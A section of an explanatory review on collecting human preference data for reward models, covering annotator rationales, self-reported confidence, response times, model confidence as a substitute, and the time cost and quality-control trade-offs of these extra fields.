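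They also tested a penalty that needs no reasons. It discourages the network from giving very large rewards or ones that change abruptly from step to step. Three annotators then compared the resulting routes without knowing which robot had taken them. The columns show two settings for how much the learned reward counted:

| Reward model trained on | Preference rate, weight 0.1 | Preference rate, weight 0.2 | Reached goal, weight 0.1 | Reached goal, weight 0.2 |
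|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 68.3% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Adding reasons to choices alone doubled or nearly tripled the preference rate. But the penalty did at least as well without reasons, and adding them to it lowered the rate by one or two points. Nayak and colleagues still count this as support for using reasons. The tags may have worked in much the same way as the penalty, by constraining a network that had only about 315 training comparisons. Researchers could test this by shuffling the tags, as with the strength grades earlier.

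### Rationales that a model writes

Most research on training with rationales avoids the cost of human writing by having a language model write the rationales. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) gave a scalar reward model machine-written critiques along with the responses. They found that good critiques made the model more accurate and reduced the number of human comparisons it needed.

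Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to DPO. They told a language model which response had won, asked it to explain why, and trained on both the choice and the explanation:

loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt and the choice)

The number γ sets how much the rationale counts. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) had taken a similar approach with film reviews in *Modeling Annotators*, treating an annotator's highlights as further evidence about what the classifier should learn.

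After training on 3,000 records with the new method, the model beat its earlier version in about 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Plain DPO needed 9,000 records to do as well. On one of the two datasets, the model trained with the new method also gave answers less than a fifth as long as those of the plain DPO model, and was slightly more accurate on trivia questions.

In most of these experiments, the same model wrote the rationales and then learned from them. The rationales contained no new information about the annotators, because the model wrote them using only the prompt, the responses, the choice and what it already knew. They presumably helped by directing training towards differences that the model could already recognise but might not have connected with the choice. General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity, led to faster learning than detailed ones, perhaps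 because the same points applied to many pairs.

Training on poor rationales made the model much worse. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each one described the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct ones. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. The researchers did not compare either of these weaker models with plain DPO, so the results don't show how much of the improvement over plain DPO came from good rationales.

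A developer who generates rationales therefore needs a way to reject bad ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, did this for comparisons of AI-generated images, in three steps:

1. A large model sees the two images and the human choice, and writes a rationale that fits the choice.
2. The same model reads the rationale without the choice and predicts which image won. The researchers keep the rationale only if the prediction is right, which was the case for about 72%.
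3. A smaller model learns to write the surviving rationales without seeing the choice.

The smaller model agreed with people on 64.2% of one set of generated images and 80.1% of one set of edited ones. A version trained to copy the large model's judgements without the human choices scored 57.4% and 62.8%. Including the human choices therefore improved agreement on both sets, even though no human wrote a reason.

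The check in the second step tests only whether the rationale points to the right winner, although Wang, Wei and colleagues say it rejects hallucinations. Their prescribed format has a line naming the winner on each quality, so a rationale could pass by stating the result. A rationale that invents a flaw in the losing image would also pass.

### What human text adds

Direct comparisons of human and machine rationales come from other tasks and favour machines or find no difference. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatic highlights in reviews were as helpful as human ones. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), rationales went into the models' prompts instead of their training data. Machine-written rationales improved one model's performance by 34%, compared with 15%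 for human ones, and human rationales made another model worse. The machine-written rationales followed a systematic framework, so the difference may be due more to their structure than to who wrote them.

Machine-written rationales may be just as useful as human ones for teaching a model what generally makes a response good, and they are far easier to obtain. The reason to collect human rationales is that they can contain information a model cannot infer from the record.

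Some of this information is factual. In the earlier medicines example, a pharmacist could name the interaction that makes one response dangerous. A model that lacked this information might attribute the cautious response's win to its careful tone and learn to prefer caution everywhere. The pharmacist's advantage will shrink as models learn more and get better at looking things up.

The annotator's own reason is harder to replace with a model's explanation. If a model is told that the annotator preferred the response that said to store rice for three to four days, it will probably write that the other response could make someone ill. If the annotator had only liked the tidier wording, the model's explanation would be better to learn from but would misstate the reason for the choice, and an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the annotator had noticed the health risk. The same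 problem arises with matters of taste, where several reasons are equally plausible and only the annotator can say which one applied.

A rationale written by a human annotator can also show that a choice was a mistake. If the annotator cites a false claim in the chosen response as the reason for preferring it, the developer has grounds to remove the record. A model asked to justify the same choice will instead generate reasons that support it.

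Human rationales are therefore likely to be most valuable where a model cannot explain the choice people made. Wang, Wei and colleagues already identify many of these cases by checking whether the model's explanation leads back to the human choice. They discard the rationales that fail this check, about 28% of the total. A developer could instead send those pairs back to annotators and ask them to explain their choices.

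## Self-reported confidence and its substitutes

Of the seven collection schemes described earlier, only OpenAI's summarisation project had a confidence scale, although asking annotators how sure they are takes only one question. Researchers have also tried using response time, agreement between annotators, and model confidence, none of which requires an extra question.

### What a confidence answer could do

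Stated confidence can determine how much a label counts. When it is used as a soft label for a single vote, a confidence of 0.9 leads to a reward gap of 2.20, and a confidence of 0.6 leads to a gap of 0.41.

Confidence can also show when a second opinion is worth getting. Suppose one annotator chooses A and another, who is right 70% of the time, chooses B. If the first annotator was justifiably 95% sure, A still has an 89% chance of being right, so the label should stay the same. If the first was only 60% sure, the chance falls to 39% and the label should change. *CAMEL* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models. The model gives a quick verdict and writes a longer assessment only if it assigned the two possible verdicts nearly equal probabilities. On the training data, accuracy rose sharply with the model's confidence.

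A low confidence rating may also mean that the annotator could not check the responses. In that case the developer needs an expert or a reference source, because another uninformed vote is little help. An answer of 50% is as ambiguous as a tie, so a separate "cannot judge" option is clearer. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* had this option even though they had technical degrees and could see a reference answer.

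### Combining three votes

Suppose three annotators judge which of two responses is factually correct. One chooses A with a confidence of 0.9, and the other two choose B with a confidence of 0.6 each. A majority vote would give B. If the annotators' errors are independent, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a developer can instead add the log-odds of the votes, counting those for B as negative:

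log(0.9 / 0.1) − log(0.6 / 0.4) − log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 9 − log 1.5 − log 1.5 = log 4

The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of A, or 80%. This is correct only if the annotators are well calibrated, meaning that they are right 90% of the time when they say 90%. The result changes quickly if the first annotator is overconfident:

| How often the first annotator is right when claiming 90% | Chance that A is correct |
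|---|---|
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 60% | 40% |

Below about 69%, B is the better answer, and a developer who trusted the stated 90% would have done better with a simple majority vote.

### Crowdsourced labels

Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores*, tested whether confidence helps when many people are badly calibrated. They asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between two names for the bird in each of ten photographs and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.455), but many were clearly overconfident or underconfident.

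Oyama and colleagues started from the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each worker is without knowing the right answers. It begins with provisional labels, estimates each worker's error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the labels, and repeats. The researchers also estimated how often each worker reports high confidence when right and when wrong. If a worker reports high confidence for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a report of high confidence doubles the odds that the answer is right, and a report of low confidence divides them by three. If both rates are 80%, the report has no effect. A simpler version of the model used the same rates for all workers.

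They ran a second experiment on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing service, in which 42 workers answered 120 yes-or-no questions of general knowledge.

| Task | Votes per item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 5 | Confidence with individual rates was clearly best |
| Birds | 10 | Both confidence models beat majority voting and Dawid–Skene |
| Birds | 50 | Majority voting did as well as the other methods |
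| General knowledge | 5 | Confidence with shared rates was best, then individual rates |
| General knowledge | 10 | Majority voting did as well as the confidence models |

Self-reported confidence helped when there were few votes, as is usual in preference data. In the bird task with five votes, the model that did not account for workers' individual habits lost part of this benefit.

It is less clear why shared rates did better on general knowledge. Oyama and colleagues suggest that the workers there differed less in their average confidence. But before fitting the models, they had converted each reported confidence to "high" or "low" relative to that worker's median, which removes most differences in average confidence. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.455 does not explain the improvement. The models mainly used which questions each worker felt surer about. With only ten photographs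 in the bird task, the difference between the two experiments could also be due to chance.

Converting answers to "high" or "low" also prevents one vote with complete confidence from outweighing any number of others. This would happen under the simple formula because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave 0% or 100% in more than 60% of cases, and they note that people may need training to express confidence as a probability.

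Self-reported confidence should be most valuable when most annotators are wrong. Baba's *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* explains that methods that infer reliability from agreement often fail on tasks that need specialised knowledge. In the earlier medicines example, such a method would rate a pharmacist as unreliable if most other annotators had missed the interaction. A confidence question makes it possible to give the pharmacist's answer more weight, provided that the others admit they are guessing.

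Payment can encourage annotators to admit uncertainty. *A Pricing mechanism for task quality-control in crowdsourcing*, by Oka, Okimoto and colleagues, proposes offering workers several reward plans as part of a scheme that uses their confidence. A standard forecasting formula shows how such an incentive can work. A worker who states confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² dollars if right and 1 − c² if wrong. Someone with a 60% chance of being right earns 76 cents on average by saying 0.6, but only 67 cents by saying 0.9. To pay workers this way, the developer has to know the right answer to at least some of the questions.

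### When there is no right answer

No published experiment appears to have repeated this test with comparisons of language-model responses. The closest evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that low-confidence labels were still worth including in training. This suggests giving them less weight rather than discarding them.

The crowdsourcing results should carry over to comparisons that depend on a fact, such as whether a piece of code runs, but they are a poor guide to matters of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference annotation usually has no true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different responses.

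Adding log-odds would then give a misleading answer. Suppose ten annotators compare a playful response with a formal one, and all are 90% sure. Six choose the playful response and four the formal one. Four votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining two give odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, in favour of the playful response. The developer needs to know that about 60% of people prefer it, which is lost in the combined figure.

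The wording of the confidence question also matters more when the comparison is a matter of taste. "How sure are you?" could mean "Are you sure you prefer this one?" or "Are you sure other people would?", and someone who loves an unusual joke might answer 100% to the first and 30% to the second.

### What response times could add

Recording how long an annotator takes to decide requires almost no extra effort. In psychology experiments, people usually decide faster when they have a clear preference and more slowly when the options seem almost equal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) explains this with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and decides once the total in favour of one reaches a threshold. The total moves quickly towards the better option when the two differ greatly in value, but fluctuates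 for longer before reaching a threshold when they are almost equal.

With the threshold set to 1 and a difference in value of r, the chance of choosing the better option is σ(2r) and the average decision time is tanh(r) / r, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. These formulas give:

| Difference in value (r) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
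| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

If the difference doubles from 2 to 4, people's choices barely change but their decision time falls by about half. Decision times are therefore most informative when choices are nearly unanimous. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of reward models, error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially with their method. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

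The time an annotator needs to read language-model responses depends on the text, so an annotator may answer slowly just because a response is long. Researchers who study choices between pictures, by contrast, often treat the time needed to take in the options as constant.

Response time also reflects how easy a choice is, which can differ from how much it matters. An annotator can spot a misspelling of "necessary" in a second but may need several minutes to check whether two medicines are safe together. So response time is closer to a measure of confidence than of preference strength.

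Still, response times could help a developer weigh a large group's weak preferences against a small group's strong ones. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer A (r = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (r = 2). In the drift-diffusion model, A wins about 52% of the votes, although the average difference in value is 0.25 in favour of B. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that a developer with enough choices and response times can recover this average, even if every annotator is anonymous and votes only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times in a similar model so that a reward model can adapt to people whose preferences it has not seen.

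The main proof by Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold. If some people are hastier, the method counts their quick choices as strong preferences and gives them too much influence. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, not on language-model responses.

### How ResponseRank works

ResponseRank, the ranking method by Kaufmann and colleagues, can use response times in place of strength grades. It compares times only within one annotator's answers, so it needs no common threshold, and a faster reader can't be mistaken for someone with stronger preferences. A developer can narrow these groups of answers further, for example to one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length.

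Within each group, ResponseRank sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. The reward model then learns to produce reward gaps in the same order, with the largest gap for the fastest comparison.

The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the chance of picking an item next is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Here, the score of each comparison is its reward gap. Suppose an annotator answered three comparisons in 12, 20 and 45 seconds, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of the correct order is:

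(7.39 / 12.76) × (2.72 / 5.37) × (1.65 / 2.65) = 0.183

The loss is −log 0.183 = 1.70. If the gaps were 0.5, 1 and 2 instead, the model would still predict every choice correctly, but the loss would be 3.58 because the order of the strengths is wrong. The dummy item also makes the model learn which response was preferred, since a comparison is likely to rank above it only if its gap is positive. For a single comparison with gap g, the formula becomes e^g / (e^g + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability, so a developer can also include records that have no response time.

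### Simulated times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on invented items with known values. They simulated choices and response times in three ways, then divided the comparisons among five imaginary annotators who worked at different speeds. Each model learned from only 50 comparisons. These are the average accuracies over 100 runs:

| How the times were simulated | Plain Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | Without separating annotators | With shuffled times |
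|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Random error | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the plain model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. The saving was smallest with drift-diffusion, the best-supported account of how people decide. ResponseRank also learned the sizes of the differences better. With drift-diffusion times, the correlation between predicted and true sizes was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the plain model.

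The last two columns show that using misleading times is much worse than using none, as is pooling times across annotators who work at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the pooled version stayed slightly above the plain model, but in their detailed results it scored 4 to 6 points below.

### Real times and real annotators

They then used MultiPref, the dataset in which four annotators graded each pair. It is one of the few datasets that record how long annotators spent. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one randomly chosen vote per pair and compared several ways of ranking the comparisons. The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2:

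| Ranking based on | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Bradley–Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Time spent | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Real response times were no more useful than a random order. One likely reason is that the recorded times include rating several qualities and writing justifications as well as making the choice. Within each annotator's comparisons, time had a typical correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with how much the four annotators agreed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may work better in a simpler task, such as a quick forced choice. Until someone tries this with language-model responses, the evidence for using response times there comes from simulations and other kinds of decision.

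Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, a difference well within what chance could produce. MultiPref has only two grades of strength, so for a third of the comparisons, the researchers could not find a comparison of a different grade from the same annotator to pair with it.

Using agreement raised the score by 3.0 points and matched the plain model with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four votes per pair, so this still required about 2.8 times as many votes. The extra votes alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers gave the plain model the average of all four opinions as a soft label, its score fell by 0.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Ranking the comparisons seems to be a better way to use the votes.

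The agreement measure also depends on the strength question, so it mixes agreement with strength, as NVIDIA's averaged grades do. It counts each clear preference as 1 and each slight preference as 0.5, subtracts opposing votes, and divides the total by four. The result is 0.5 if all four annotators slightly prefer A, and also if three clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B.

### A model's confidence

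Some researchers use a model's confidence instead of a person's. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small reward model on 30% of the human comparisons in a dataset and had it label the rest. They then used those labels to train a larger model. In one version, they kept only the pairs with the widest gaps between the small model's scores. For their OPT models, an older family of open models from Meta, these were the average results:

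| Labels used to train the larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Small model's most confident 30% | 70.0% |
| All of the small model's labels | 66.7% |
| Human labels | 65.7% |

The success rate is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above one from before preference training. The researchers' main method keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a weight between 0 and 1:

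weight = 2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05.

A small model's labels could be better than the human labels it learned from, because one person's vote on one pair is noisy, and a model trained on thousands of votes averages out much of the noise. Wu's participants, for example, often disagreed with the original choices in Anthropic's dataset, one of those used here.

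The comparison has weaknesses. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used another reward model to judge the results, so the method may partly select for features that reward models score highly. The larger models started from different points, because each was first trained to write the responses that its own source of labels marked as preferred.

The small model's confidence reflects how well a pair fits patterns it has already learned, and doesn't show whether an annotator was unsure about that pair. If its training data didn't cover the interaction between two medicines, the model may confidently prefer the reassuring answer, and filtering by confidence would keep the mistake. A pharmacist's doubt and a small model's confidence should not be treated the same way, even if both could be recorded as 0.9.

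### Disagreement and doubt

Developers who don't ask about confidence may be tempted to use disagreement instead. But people can disagree without any of them being unsure, and they can agree when all of them are guessing:

| Pair of responses | Is each annotator sure? | Do annotators agree? | What another vote would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misspells "necessary" | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
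| One is playful, the other formal | Yes | No | A better estimate of how many people prefer each |
| One warns of a drug interaction that everyone half remembers | No | Yes | Little, unless it comes from a pharmacist |
| Both explain an unfamiliar theorem | No | No | Little, unless it comes from a mathematician |

A developer who filtered by agreement would keep the medicines pair as settled and discard the playful one as unreliable. Adding log-odds does not solve this problem. If ten annotators each choose the warning with a confidence of 0.6, the formula gives a combined probability of 98%. But if they all half remember the same newspaper article, their errors are not independent, and the true probability may still be about 60%.

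Votes alone often can't show whether annotators disagreed after careful judgment or some of them picked at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator does one or the other on each pair. Suppose 65% of votes go to response A. Everyone could have been careful, with 65% of people preferring A, or 80% could prefer A with half the votes random, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% is also 65%. The reward model should learn a gap of 0.62 between the two responses in the first case and 1.39 in the second.

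Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, as the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. If careful annotators have firm preferences, they will make the same choice when they see a pair again. In the case where half the votes are random, they would do so only 62.5% of the time.

Inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. More votes from the same annotators would not have corrected this, because their inconsistency biased the ratings in a particular direction.

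## What the extra fields cost and how they change the choice

Every extra question takes time that annotators could have spent on more comparisons. No published study appears to have timed comparisons of AI responses with and without each field, so the best measurements come from related tasks. Annotators can answer a question about strength or confidence with one click, which probably adds a few seconds. The time added by giving a reason is much less certain, with measurements ranging from almost none to a doubling of the task time.

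### Time and pay

The lowest figure comes from *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged how relevant web pages were to a search query. In one version, workers only rated the page on a four-point scale. In another, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 27 seconds without the excerpt and 29 seconds with it.

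The increase in time will probably be larger in most annotation projects. Only 8% of the workers completed 20 tasks, although they supplied about half of the judgements. Even these workers took longer to reach full speed when they had to find an excerpt. Pasting a passage is also quicker than composing an explanation. The annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' film-review experiment took about twice as long when they highlighted evidence, probably because they marked eight or nine passages per review.

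In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested something closer to a written rationale. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place. In the longer version, some also justified their answer in a text box, and some read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their mind. The median time for 20 sentences rose from 15 minutes to 25, or from 45 seconds per sentence to 75. The extra 30 seconds includes reading other people's arguments, and workers did not have to justify every answer, so it is only a rough guide to how long a rationale takes to write.

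Live discussion takes far longer. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items, or 24 minutes per item.

Typing speed gives a rough lower limit on the time a written justification adds to a preference comparison. HelpSteer3's guidelines allow justifications of 10 to 50 words, which take 15 to 75 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Thinking about what to write would add to this.

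McDonnell and colleagues paid 5 cents per task with or without the excerpt. At their speeds, experienced workers earned $6.67 an hour without it and $6.21 with it, so the workers bore the small extra cost. For managed workforces, the available figures are vendors' own prices. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) quote $6.12 an hour for iMerit, a company that sells annotation through Amazon, in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. That price covers general annotation work and doesn't show what a client would pay for added rationales or for annotators with specialist degrees.

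There is even less evidence on fatigue. Drapeau and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between workers who only answered and workers who also justified and reconsidered every answer. But workers in that experiment saw only ten sentences after the training questions, and an annotator who writes reasons all day may well tire sooner than one who only answers.

### How explaining changes the choice

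Asking for a reason can affect the choice even if nobody reads the answer. McDonnell and colleagues compared workers' judgements with expert labels for 700 web pages, counting each page simply as relevant or not:

| Judgements used | Rating only | With an excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% |
| Five workers combined | 86% | 92% |

They ignored the content of the excerpts here, so the improvement must have come from how workers behaved or from which workers took the task. They suggest that having to give evidence makes people think harder and discourages cheating.

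The 15-point gain for a single worker is probably too high, because the two figures in the "rating only" column are inconsistent. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote will be right only 76% of the time. For the majority vote to reach 86%, each worker would have to be right about 72% of the time, so the true gain may be closer to 8 points.

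Drapeau and colleagues found a similar gain with free text. Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while those who also had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time on their initial answers. They wrote each justification after answering, so the gain could have come from knowing they would have to defend the answer. They may also have learned the rules from opposing arguments they read about earlier sentences, and the researchers could not rule out that the groups differed in who stayed to the end.

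The effect does not appear everywhere. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, asked workers to explain their image labels when they disagreed with others. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the explanations alone did not make the labels more accurate.

Explaining can also make judgements worse. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people settle on reasons that come to mind easily and are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit.

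The web-page and jam experiments both used experts as the standard but reached opposite results, probably because a worker can quote evidence of relevance from a web page, while much of what makes a jam good is hard to describe. Comparisons of AI responses include both kinds of judgement. An annotator can easily write that one response gets a date wrong or ignores a word limit. Explaining why one poem is moving and another is flat is much harder, so an annotator who has to give a reason may choose the poem that rhymes more neatly because that is easier to explain.

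Requiring a rationale is more likely to improve choices about correctness than choices about taste. A developer could test this by asking for reasons on a random half of the pairs and, for factual prompts, comparing the choices in both halves with known answers. For creative prompts, the developer would only need to check whether the explained choices favoured features that are easy to name, such as rhyme, length or formatting.

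AI annotators seem to be affected very little. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score pairs of responses under different instructions, then trained a smaller model on the resulting preferences with DPO. These are the smaller model's average scores on five benchmarks:

| Instructions to the AI annotator | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
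| Score both responses | 41.47 | 41.75 |
| Score both, following general guidelines | 41.30 | 41.23 |

Neither difference is large enough to matter. Adding detailed guidelines for each task to the version with explanations lowered the score to 40.33, while scoring one response at a time without explanations raised it to 43.45. Asking people for reasons is mainly meant to stop them from rushing through a boring task. Models don't rush in this way, so these results are weak evidence about people.

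### Whether to ask for the choice first

If explaining can distort a preference, one remedy is to record the choice before asking for details. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of computer-generated speech in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons. For each one, they listened to two recordings of the same text and chose "Model A", "Model B", "Both Good" or "Both Bad". The website then locked the choice and showed a second page, where they compared the recordings on six qualities, such as expressiveness and background noise.

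Anand and colleagues wanted to avoid overloading people and to prevent "post-hoc rationalization". They did not test the questions in another order, so the study does not show whether locking changed anyone's choice. Locking also protects only the choice. Someone who has just committed to Model A has a reason to rate its expressiveness highly too, so the six ratings may not be the independent breakdown that the researchers describe. A classifier predicted the overall choice from these ratings 86.1% of the time in languages it had not trained on. That would happen whether the six qualities determined the choice or people adjusted their ratings to match it.

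After a few comparisons, annotators know what is on the second page and may start to think about expressiveness and noise while they listen, which the lock can't prevent.

NVIDIA's annotators work in the opposite order, rating each response on several qualities before they compare the two. This makes them more likely to check correctness before choosing, which suits a scheme with detailed guidelines. But it also ties the comparison to the listed qualities. Choosing first suits a developer better if they want to know what people like without being given a list of qualities to consider.

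Locking the choice before asking for a reason is a problem for factual questions, because an annotator who notices a mistake while explaining can no longer correct the choice. A safer design would store the original choice, ask for the reason, and then let the annotator revise the choice, keeping both versions. Comparing the two would also show developers how often explaining changes their annotators' choices, and on which kinds of prompts.

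### Catching careless annotators

Rationales can save money on quality control, which is expensive for preference data because an expert's disagreement does not prove that an annotator was careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 comparisons to assess one annotator reliably, which would take about 3 to 17 hours at two minutes each. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows what share of people would prefer each response.

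Their cheaper alternative is to give annotators some pairs twice. If an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest, the chance of giving the same answer both times is:

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ measures how unstable careful judgements are, from 0 (perfectly stable) to 1 (no better than chance). If δ is 0, an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs will repeat 97.5% of choices, and one who is careful on 80% will repeat 90%. About 100 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

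But careful judgements may be much less stable than this. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, participants chose the same side only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ would be 0.64. The two annotators would then repeat 67.1% and 64.4% of their choices, and telling them apart would take more than 3,000 repeated pairs. A move to "about the same" counted as a change in that test, so δ would probably be lower in a forced choice.

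With a rationale, a checker can review a judgement without repeating the task. McDonnell and colleagues automated part of this checking by comparing the excerpts that different workers had chosen for the same page. Keeping only judgements whose excerpts closely resembled someone else's raised the accuracy of five workers' combined judgements from 92% to 96%. The method works because excerpts come from the page, so workers who find the same evidence submit nearly the same words. Two annotators who notice the same error in an AI response may describe it differently, so a filter for free-text rationales would have to compare meanings rather than wording.

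A second person can also review the judgement and its excerpt. In another version of the web-page task, reviewers took 26 seconds on average to confirm or change an earlier worker's judgement, about as long as making a new one. One worker and one reviewer together reached 85% accuracy, compared with 80% for a worker alone. McDonnell and colleagues also report that review fixed 82% of the original errors and introduced no new ones. Fixing that many errors would raise accuracy to 96%, which matches their result for four reviewers combined, so a developer should not expect it from one reviewer.

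Showing people someone else's reasons can also mislead them. In an early version of MicroTalk, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments persuaded to fix a wrong one. Arguments written by the researchers changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments written by other workers, but those changes were no more likely to be improvements. For preference data, it would be safer to let the second annotator choose before seeing the first one's rationale, so that the two votes remain independent.

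### Rationales written with a language model

An annotator can now pick a response at random, paste the pair into a chatbot and get a fluent reason in seconds, so rationales no longer deter cheating in the way McDonnell and colleagues expected. They thought that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer should take at least as much effort as doing the task properly.

It is unclear how often annotators do this, and developers have different rules. NVIDIA banned language models for HelpSteer3-Preference. For a dataset described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company Skywork AI let annotators consult a language model while judging, but they could not rely on it entirely and remained responsible for the final decision.

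Automatic quality checks could even favour machine-written text. If two careless annotators use the same chatbot, their reasons may be very similar, so a filter that selects for overlap would keep both and might discard a careful annotator who noticed something unusual. Drapeau and colleagues selected workers whose justifications had a high reading level. This worked well in 2016, but it would now select anyone who pasted in polished prose.

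How much value the rationale loses depends on what the model contributed. If an annotator writes rough notes in Korean and a model turns them into clear English, the reason is still the annotator's. If the annotator tells the model only which response won, the developer could have generated the same text without paying an annotator. The worst case is when the model also makes the choice, because the preference direction is then no longer a human judgement and the developer cannot easily tell.

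A ban on chatbots is difficult to enforce, especially when annotators work from home. A developer could instead build a writing tool into the annotation website and store each annotator's original notes alongside the edited version. Because the notes can be short and ungrammatical, each rationale might also take less time. Annotators who only want help with their writing would no longer need a separate chatbot, though others could still copy their notes from one.

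### What 300 minutes can buy

Suppose a developer has 300 minutes of annotators' time. If each comparison takes two minutes, the annotators can complete 150. Adding a one-minute rationale to every comparison would reduce this to 100. A five-second strength question instead of the rationale would reduce it to 144, and adding a five-second confidence question as well would reduce it to 138.

The developer could also spend the time on several annotators per pair or on more careful checking. To compare these options, suppose that each pair has a right answer and that one annotator finds it 70% of the time. Three independent annotators will then reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time:

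0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Wrong labels also counteract right ones in training. If the errors are random, n labels with accuracy p are worth roughly n × (2p − 1)² labels without errors. The last column of this illustration uses that formula:

| Use of 300 minutes | Pairs | Accuracy | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice per pair | 150 | 70% | 24 |
| Choice and rationale, if accuracy stays the same | 100 | 70% | 16 |
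| Choice and rationale, if accuracy rises by 7 points | 100 | 77% | 29 |
| Majority of three choices | 50 | 78.4% | 16 |
| One choice with four minutes of checking, if accuracy rises by 10 points | 75 | 80% | 27 |

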